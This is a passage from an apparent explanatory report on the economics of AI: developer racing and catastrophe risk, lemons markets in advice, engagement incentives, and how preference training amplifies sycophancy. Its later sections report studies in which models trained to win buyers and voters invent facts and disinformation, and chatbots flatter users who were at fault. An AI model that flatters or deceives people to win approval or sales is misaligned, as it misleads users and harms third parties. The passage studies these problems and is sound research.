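where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and 1.39 means 75%.

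Whether a developer will accept one more month of delay depends on four numbers:

- N is the number of developers, which is 3.
- r is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. It is 0.25%.
- κ measures how much a head start helps in winning the market. At 0.075, a one-month lead improves a developer's odds against each rival by about 8%, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5.
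- π is the part of the total payoff that goes only to the winner. It is 0.5, so half of what each developer can expect is its chance at the prize, and it keeps the other half whoever wins.

If the three developers are level, each has a one-third chance of the prize. If one falls a month behind by waiting, its chance drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a relative loss of 5%. The prize makes up half of the developer's expected payoff, so the total payoff falls by 2.5%, or κ(N − 1)π/N in symbols. Receiving the payoff a month later reduces its value by another 0.25%, which brings the total loss to 2.75%.

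Now take the benefit. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if all the developers wait a month. If only one of them waits, only its own system becomes safer, so the hazard falls by V/N. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least 2.75%. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

Under a common rule, all three wait together. The hazard falls by the full V and nobody loses ground to a rival, so the only cost is the later payoff. The condition is just

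V ≥ r = 0.25%

which is 33 times lower. Suppose a month's delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.05, or 5%. The three developers would gladly accept a rule that imposed it. Without the rule none of them would wait, since each would give up 2.75% of its payoff to reduce the hazard by about 1.7%.

Two problems raise the threshold. Rivals share the benefit of one developer's caution, and this externality changes r to Nr. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5%.

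### What the numbers can and cannot support

Gan then calculates how fast developers would go in different situations:

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
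| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. Progress continues because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% probability of catastrophe, the 18 months and the three developers are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half of their computing power for research, and chose the value of κ that makes this true. The model therefore can't be evidence that developers will race this hard, but it shows how strong the contest would have to be if they did.

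Assuming a lower starting risk changes the results considerably. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, racing developers accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%. This is about seven times the threshold under a common rule, compared with 33 times at the higher starting risk. A common rule would then lower the risk from 25% to 3.8%.

If the danger is below about 12%, a contest isn't needed to explain the speed assumed in the model, because developers would use more than half of their computing power for research even if speed didn't help them win. Jones cites median estimates from researchers of 5% or 10%, which are below that limit. Gan replies that such estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general. That is reasonable, but it means the contest plays a large role only under a more pessimistic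 view than the typical researcher's.

Even when the risk is 75%, how much of it can be attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 63 of the 69 points, or 91%. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard that its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%, compared with 44% in the case with a 25% risk.

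The answers differ because the effects of the two problems multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard in effect gives triple weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Fixing either problem alone would help a lot, so asking which one is responsible makes little sense.

The benefit of delay also depends on researchers learning about safety during the extra months. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and Gan finds that developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The common rule in the model maximizes the developers' combined earnings. It ignores what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not an estimate of what would be best for society.

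### Do more rivals make it worse?

In Gan's model, the threshold for accepting a month's delay rises with the number of developers, from 5.0% with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates.

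Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before he and his co-authors found that more firms make the race riskier. In his model, the danger depends only on the least careful developer, just as the island's protection depends on its lowest dyke. Being less careful also makes a developer's technology stronger in the contest for a prize. A developer that is more careful than its rivals therefore reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all developers end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one that most wants to win.

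The risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers. Suppose the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and the danger rises in proportion to recklessness. When a stronger technology gives only a moderate advantage in the contest, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% risk of catastrophe with two developers and 4.5% with five. When even a small advantage nearly decides the contest, the risk is about 42% with two and 32% with five. These are the lowest risks among the stable outcomes. Complete recklessness by everyone is always stable too, because no developer gains by being the only careful one.

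Extra rivals help because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat all of them, so a developer gains less from taking a risk. Its own loss in a catastrophe stays almost the same however many others share it, or as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead." In Gan's main version, by contrast, each developer's research adds a smaller part of the total danger when there are more developers, so each has less reason to hold back.

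Both models are plausible, and neither has been tested against data from AI companies. Polborn's seems closer to the truth if one reckless release is enough to cause the worst outcome, and Gan's if the danger builds up from many developers' work. Merging three developers into two would reduce the risk in one model and increase it in the other, though in both models a single developer would have nobody to race.

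### Slowing down alone, publishing, and mandatory safety work

In Polborn's model, a careful developer that slows down achieves nothing as long as the others continue. Gan finds that slowing down alone does help, but only 27% as much as holding every developer to the same limit. When one of three developers cuts its research to that limit, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is a large reduction in absolute terms, but the careful developer gives up most of its chance at the prize to achieve it.

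A careful firm's rivals may not slow down at all. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down if the firm's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, for small changes, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every developer keeps anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. A voluntary promise by all three developers to follow the common limit would not last, because each could gain by breaking it.

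Open publication works much better in theory. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability together. A developer that did less research would slow its rivals as much as itself. It would therefore accept a month's delay in the same cases as under the common rule, and Gan's threshold would fall from 8.25% to 0.25%.

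This result depends on developers publishing all their research immediately. If they publish late or keep some research private, they can still get a head start. Gan also doesn't consider that foreign competitors can read published findings. He defines the danger as AI systems pursuing their own goals, so his result doesn't account for what criminals might do with the same knowledge. Publishing everything would also give developers less reason to invest, as forced sharing of safety research would.

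Mandatory safety research reduces risk much less when developers remain free to speed up. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Safer systems make a month's delay less valuable, so developers speed up and lose part of the gain. In this case, they put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. This suggests that the model overstates how much developers would speed up, because it doesn't count income from customers. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon struggle to pay for its computers.

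Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much from going faster as before, and he predicts that it will not slow the race. It could still reduce the risk if the audits lead companies to do more or better safety work. His model does not cover how well the audits will work.

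### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Bob and Sally faced over the radio station. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any agreement between the United States and China would be very unstable, because each would be tempted to race ahead and gain a decisive lead.

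*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this. The temptation to race alone exists only if winning alone is worth the risk, and for a developer that fears a catastrophe enough, it isn't. The earlier example with two firms shows the difference. The table gives a firm's expected payoff at three levels of risk:

| Risk of catastrophe | Both stop | It races alone | Both race | It stops alone |
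|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 60 | 15 | −30 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | −20 | −60 |
| 30% | 0 | −20 | −55 | −90 |

At a 10% risk there is no dilemma, because both firms would rather race than have both stop. At 20% they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm wants to race whatever the other does, so they end up at −20 instead of the 0 they would get if both stopped. At 30%, a firm that expects its rival to stop also wants to stop, because it would get −20 by racing and 0 by stopping. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other to show up.

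If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, the change to a stag hunt happens at a risk of

W / (W + D)

In the example this is 100/400, or 25%. The figure falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the figure, because a firm that expects its rival to stop doesn't expect to lose.

This is a good argument against the claim that an agreement is impossible, but it doesn't show that a frightened developer will stop alone. At a 30% risk, a firm whose rival is racing gets −55 by racing and −90 by stopping. Both firms racing is therefore as stable as both stopping. The stag hunt and the "suicide region" can both be right because *Strategic Preemption* describes what a firm does when it expects its rival to continue, while the forum post describes what becomes possible when a firm can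 trust its rival to stop.

Stopping alone can make sense if the loser's AI is dangerous too. The example so far has assumed that only the winner's AI matters. Suppose instead that each firm's AI has a separate 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both firms race, the total risk is 51%, and racing is worth about −128 to each. Stopping alone is still worth −90, so it is now the better choice. A developer that believes this should slow down for purely selfish reasons, even if nobody else does. In a related argument, Grace (2026) claims in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for the one who does it.

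Much therefore depends on how bad the people in charge think a catastrophe would be for them. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, also argues that the prisoner's dilemma view rests on an unstated assumption about how bad losing control of AI would be. In Gan's model, the worst that can happen to developers is losing the value of their company, which is partly why they race so hard. Executives who also consider the danger to themselves and their families should accept more delay than his model predicts. But a commenter on the forum post points out that some leaders may hope powerful AI will let them live far longer. For them, the gain from winning could be nearly as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt only when the risk of catastrophe is close to 50%.

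What an agreement needs also depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side will break the agreement unless somebody punishes violations. In a stag hunt, each side only needs to be sure that the other is keeping the agreement, which is easier in principle but still hard if research is secret. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh found, in a model with two firms, that high risk rules out endless racing but hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to slow down together. *Strategic Preemption* adds that checking on each other's research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one side could break away.

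The forum post also assumes that both sides agree about the risk, and the heads of AI companies clearly don't. Suppose one firm in the example believes the risk is 10% and the other believes it is 30%. The optimistic firm expects to gain 60 by racing alone, so it will race even if it is certain its rival has stopped. The worried firm knows this, and it will race too unless it thinks its own AI would add to the danger. Reassurance that rivals will stop is enough for developers that are already afraid, but an agreement that includes the most optimistic developer has to make that developer lose more by racing than it expects to gain.

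## Why can flattery and falsehood earn more than truth?

Even if developers stopped racing, they would still have reasons to sell flattering or false answers. Customers often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and sometimes they enjoy the wrong one more. Some companies also earn money when a user believes something false about a product.

### A market for lemons in advice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract protects her usually can't judge the answer, or she wouldn't have needed to ask. She may never find out whether it was right, because the contract may never end up in court. A lot of advice is like this, which makes it a credence good.

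The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how bad goods can drive good ones off the market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons", so they offer the same price for any car, based on average quality. That price is too low for people with good cars, who stop selling them. The average car for sale then gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

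An invented example applies this to two legal assistants. One developer pays lawyers to check its assistant's answers, and the other doesn't.

| Per customer, per month | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the customer | $30 | $10 |
| Cost to the developer | $18 | $4 |
| Total gain | $12 | $6 |

If customers could tell the checked assistant from the unchecked one, they would choose the checked one. At a price of $23, it would leave them $7 better off, while the unchecked one would leave them only $6 better off even if its developer made no profit.

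Suppose customers can't tell the two assistants apart and think each is equally likely to be the checked one. They will pay up to $20 for either. At that price, the careful developer earns $2 per customer and the careless one earns $16. The careful developer could also earn $16 by dismissing its lawyers, and its customers wouldn't notice. If customers suspect this, they will pay less. Once they think an assistant has less than a 40% chance of being checked, they will pay less than $18, so checking loses money. Only unchecked assistants remain, and half of the possible gain is lost.

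This problem is harder than the one with used cars. Someone who buys a bad car finds out when it breaks down and can warn other people about the dealer, but someone who buys bad legal advice may not realize it is bad and may even recommend it to friends.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, write that people without the expertise to check an answer judge it by its fluency, confidence, length and surface plausibility. All of these are much cheaper to produce than accuracy. If $1 spent on confident wording convinces customers as effectively as $14 spent on lawyers, a profit-maximising developer won't hire the lawyers.

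An answer also seems more likely to be right when it matches what we already believe. This rewards sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies the problem in a theoretical model where an evaluator with some knowledge chooses between a well-informed AI system and an uninformed one. The uninformed system can win more often by guessing what she wants to hear. She can counter this by picking the more extreme answer when both fit what she knows, because it is less likely to be flattery. But this requires some knowledge of the subject, and many people who ask for advice have very little.

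### What people say they want and what they reward

People do say they want the truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed how 1,500 people from 75 countries would instruct an AI system to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

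In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people in the same survey said they valued with how they rated 29,347 chatbot responses. On average, they scored the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100. But their ratings were linked at least as closely to features the survey never asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, as to text-based measures of the qualities it did ask about.

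The participants may still have been sincere about their priorities. Chen and colleagues also found that people who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it. As in the lemons problem, they may have rewarded answers that seemed factual because they had no way to check which ones were.

Other evidence suggests that people like agreement for its own sake. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that when 500 people tried three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that users gave lower ratings for respect and satisfaction to a version of a chatbot that kept to correct answers under pressure. Naveed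 and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, however, so users may have disliked that version's manner rather than its accuracy.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a company can misread its users even if it only wants to please them. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping he would take the bowl away.

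In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. She looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. The reflective side decides whether to visit the platform and judges how much good the visit does her. But some items tempt the impulsive side to continue straight to the next one, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. Her expected benefit from a visit is

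(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

and the expected number of items she looks at is

1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while she is still interested, and W is what she could have gained by doing something else. The chance that she is still interested after each item is q, and the chance that the item tempts her to continue regardless is p. The first part of each formula covers the time when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time when she would rather have left.

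Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She then looks at ten items that she wants to see and gains 0.5 from each. Making the items more tempting changes the results as follows:

| Chance that an item tempts her to continue | Items per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

Engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, is highest just before the user quits, when a visit gives her no benefit. The company could also have reached 15 items per visit by holding her genuine interest for longer, which would have raised her benefit to 7.5. If the company measures only the length of visits, it can't tell these two cases apart.

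More tempting content may benefit the user at first if items become more valuable as they become more tempting. Suppose the value of an item rises by 0.04 for every ten percentage points of temptation. Her benefit then peaks at 6, when half of the items tempt her to continue. Engagement keeps rising beyond that point, until she looks at nearly 19 items and again gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about online platforms in general, but a chatbot can have the same effect. A reply that ends with a compliment and an intriguing question may keep someone talking after she has what she came for. Their model assumes the company wants to help its users but misunderstands them. A company that earns money from longer visits has less reason to correct that misunderstanding.

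### How approval gets into the model

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kazeev and Phan argue that this teaches the chatbot to give answers that feel right to people in the moment, instead of the accurate answers they say they want.

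Training can turn a small bias in people's choices into a large one in the chatbot. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to an equally good neutral one 55% of the time. The odds are 55 to 45, and the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, or about 0.2. In a common version of the method, training ideally multiplies the chatbot's own odds of flattering by

e^(0.2 / β)

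where β measures how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold. A chatbot that used to flatter half the time would now do it 88% of the time.

The bias in real data is uneven, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so training on these data doesn't simply reward flattery. The harm comes from cases where people prefer answers that agree with a mistake.

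### What each revenue model rewards

How a developer charges for its product also affects which answers are profitable. Suppose that an hour of conversation costs a developer $0.30 in computing, and that each customer it keeps is worth $100 in future profit. Four revenue models work as follows:

- With a subscription, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee.
- With usage pricing, she pays $1 per hour.
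- With advertising, the developer earns $0.50 per hour from showing ads, plus $1 when she clicks on one.
- With commission, it earns 5% of whatever she buys on its recommendation.

Now consider three events. In one, she talks to the chatbot for an extra hour and nothing else changes. In another, the chatbot makes a false claim about a product, and she follows its link and pays $200 for something she wouldn't otherwise have bought. In the last, she gets a correct answer that she doesn't want to hear, talks for an hour less, and becomes one percentage point more likely to leave for good. The table shows the change in the developer's profit:

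| | Extra hour | False product claim | Unwelcome correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | −$0.30 | $0 | −$0.70 |
| Usage pricing | +$0.70 | $0 | −$1.70 |
| Advertising | +$0.20 | +$1.00 | −$1.20 |
| Commission | −$0.30 | +$10.00 | −$0.70 |

The amounts are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. With usage pricing or advertising, companies earn more from longer conversations. With subscriptions, longer conversations don't directly bring in more money, and a subscriber who gets a good answer in two minutes costs the least to serve. But people who use a product often may be more likely to renew. In this example, the extra hour covers its cost if it makes the subscriber just 0.3 percentage points less likely to leave.

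Commissions give the strongest reason to deceive, that is, to cause false beliefs because they serve the goals of the speaker or its owner. If a customer is misled into buying a $200 product that is worth only $120 to her, she loses $80 so that the developer can earn a $10 commission. Most of the rest goes to the seller, and sellers who are more honest lose a sale. With subscription or usage pricing, the developer gains nothing from a false claim about the product.

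The unwelcome answer loses money under all four revenue models. A developer that gives up advertising and commission no longer gains from selling people the wrong product, but it can still gain from telling them their business plan is brilliant. This would change if the customer found out that the unwelcome answer was right. If that made her one percentage point less likely to leave, instead of more likely, the answer would earn the developer between $0.30 and $1.30, depending on the revenue model.

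### True beliefs also help other people

Even a customer who recognises an accurate answer will pay only what it is worth to her. Suppose a chatbot convinces someone that a rumour about a vaccine is false. The answer might be worth $20 to her and $30 to the people she would otherwise have infected. If checking it costs $25, the total benefit exceeds the cost, but she won't pay that much, and the others don't know they have a reason to contribute. The gap is larger with voting, because one vote rarely decides an election and so almost all of the benefit of an informed vote goes to other citizens. Investors with accurate beliefs similarly help to set prices that others rely on.

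People also learn from each other, and *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI affects this. In its example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug. Her main reward is that her own system works again. If she also posts the solution on a public forum, most of the benefit goes to future programmers.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and personal knowledge, such as how much risk an investor can afford. People acquire both when they make an effort to learn, but only the general part helps others, and they ignore that benefit when choosing how much to learn. The shared stock of general knowledge changes according to

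1 / X′ = 1 / (X + L) + d

where X is this period's stock, measured by how precise it is, X′ is the next period's, L is what people's learning adds, and d measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

For example, if d is 0.05 and L is 1, a stock of 4 stays at 4. If an AI system gives people such good personal advice that they learn half as much, L falls to 0.5 and the stock shrinks towards 2.9. Personal advice and learning are less useful to people who know less in general, so they make even less effort and the stock shrinks further. If effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. The personal advice then becomes useless, because people no longer know enough to apply it.

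In this model, very accurate personal advice can also damage shared knowledge, which complicates the case for accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a "sweet spot" of accuracy and suggests a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The users in the model know how accurate the advice is, so the proposal doesn't justify lying to them. But it would deprive people of better advice today, for example about their health, to protect knowledge in the future.

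The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, the worst outcome is less general knowledge rather than none. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model. As evidence that the problem has begun, they cite research showing less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow and on Wikipedia pages where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may write fewer posts without knowing less.

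AI systems can also spread errors. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs while people learn from the AI. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly absorbs beliefs it has already influenced, and no way of weighting its sources reliably improves what people learn. Several systems that each specialise in a community or topic do better, because an error in one doesn't automatically spread to the others.

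### When truth sells

Customers will pay for truthful answers when they can check them, just as they pay for other kinds of reliability they notice. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code, or an accountant who checks whether the books balance, will soon drop a developer whose chatbot gives wrong answers.

Repeat business extends this discipline to any lie that customers are likely to discover. A false claim pays only if

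immediate gain > chance of discovery × value of the customer

assuming that a customer who discovers the lie leaves. With a commission of $10 and a customer worth $100, lying pays only if she has less than a one in ten chance of finding out. Journalists and independent testers can make discovery more likely for many customers at once. Akerlof also pointed to guarantees and brand names as solutions to the lemons problem. But a guarantee on legal advice is useful only if somebody eventually learns that the advice was bad.

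Customers don't want unlimited flattery either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. People were also more eager to consult AI on tasks with a correct answer. The researchers found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024 among 54 other models from eight companies, but every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. The market seems to limit flattery without eliminating it, and companies may already be supplying about as much as users like.

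Many false answers have nothing to do with profit. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey, distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which an AI system produces false or nonsensical content without gaining anything from the user's response. Even evasion may not come from commercial pressure. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that models tend to avoid questions when an honest answer would be unwelcome, but that many of the preferences it measured don't seem to result from developers' economic incentives.

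Still, profit can affect which innocent mistakes get corrected. Suppose a shopping assistant makes 100 errors about products, half making the product sound better than it is and half making it sound worse. Sellers complain about the 50 errors that cost them sales, and the developer fixes them. Few customers notice the other 50, which also bring in commission, so the developer has little reason to look for them. All the remaining errors now favour the seller, even though nobody set out to deceive anyone.

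## What do experiments show about profit, flattery and deception?

If false claims survive because nobody gains from correcting them, a model trained to win customers should become less truthful even when it is told to be honest. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by training language models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. Other researchers have studied flattery by having real people talk to different chatbots and asking which they would use again.

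### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download and modify, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasively while staying faithful to the source.

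Training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two versions of a message from the same source.
2. Twenty simulated people commented on both versions and chose one. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty from short character biographies, which included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which gave it information about why a message won.

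The researchers then tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per job. GPT-4o judged each message for misconduct by answering a fixed question about it. For sales, the question was about unfair or deceptive business practices. In campaign statements and posts, any number or statistic that wasn't in the source counted as disinformation. Other questions were about populist phrases such as "take back" and about encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

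In El and Zou's main results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even 50% split, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of the choices, whereas the increases in misconduct are relative to a starting rate, which was often very low.

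The sales and election figures also combine different training runs, while the social media figures all come from one. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales made only 5.7% more deceptive pitches. The 14.0% increase comes from the Llama model trained with text feedback. For the election, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increase in misconduct from Qwen.

The next table groups the results of text feedback by run. Misconduct means deceptive practices in sales and disinformation in the other two jobs.

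| Job and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Misconduct before training | Misconduct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The increase in invented numbers in Qwen's social media posts is probably real. About 17 of its 1,024 posts contained one before training and about 49 did afterwards, and GPT-4o gave nearly the same counts in all three rounds of judging. The increase in Llama's deceptive sales pitches is much less certain. It was only three or four pitches in 1,024, and GPT-4o's counts for the untrained model ranged from 18 to 26 across the three rounds, so the difference could easily be noise. Llama's social media posts won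 more often after training but contained fewer invented numbers.

### Did the false claims win the sales?

Even where misconduct and success rose together, the misconduct may not have caused the success. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of pitches flagged as deceptive rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every extra deceptive pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would explain only 0.3 points of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. By the same calculation, invented numbers could explain at most about 40% of the gain for Qwen's social media posts.

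A company that trained a model this way could remove the extra deceptive pitches and keep nearly all of its additional sales. But somebody would have to look for those pitches, and nothing in the training gave the model or its owner a reason to. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention the material. After training with text feedback, the pitch praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description never mentions.

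How GPT-4o judged misconduct also affects what the results mean. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the article said at least 78. El and Zou count this as disinformation. A news organisation shouldn't publish an invented figure, but the article doesn't rule out a toll of 80. A true statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere would also count as disinformation, while a false statement without a number would not. El and Zou checked 20 messages for each type of misconduct by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them for every type except encouragement of harmful acts, where they agreed on 16.

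Competition for an audience can make a model less truthful, but how much depends on what that audience likes. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, the trained models won at least as often as before. Deceptive sales pitches and populist language increased again, by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Across both models, both training methods and all five types of misconduct, misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and in 13 of 20 with the second.

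El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to real people. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This suggests the pitches had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people reward deception, because nobody bought anything or found out whether a claim was true. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish made-up claims, which the simulated audience had little means of checking.

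They also argue that simulated buyers may become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them. If so, sellers will train their models to persuade other models. That could make deception easier, since a shopping agent may be easy to impress, or harder, since it can compare every claim with the manufacturer's specifications.

One safeguard did work. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's service, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

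### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

A chatbot can also please people without inventing anything, by telling them they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this in disputes between people. The researchers first gave 11 AI models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

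Some of these requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Most of the models are now outdated, so this figure may not hold for current ones.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person an approving or a disapproving chatbot.

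People who received approval were more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a clear difference to these effects.

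Participants still preferred the approving replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusting the source more. After discussing their own conflict, people with the approving chatbot rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", and people who saw their adviser as more objective were influenced more. As in the market for lemons, customers can't pick out the impartial adviser if both seem impartial.

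The experiments also show how flattery can harm somebody who isn't the customer. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Even if a user knows she is being flattered and enjoys it, a sister or flatmate who doesn't get an apology is harmed, which makes sycophancy an externality as well as a matter of taste.

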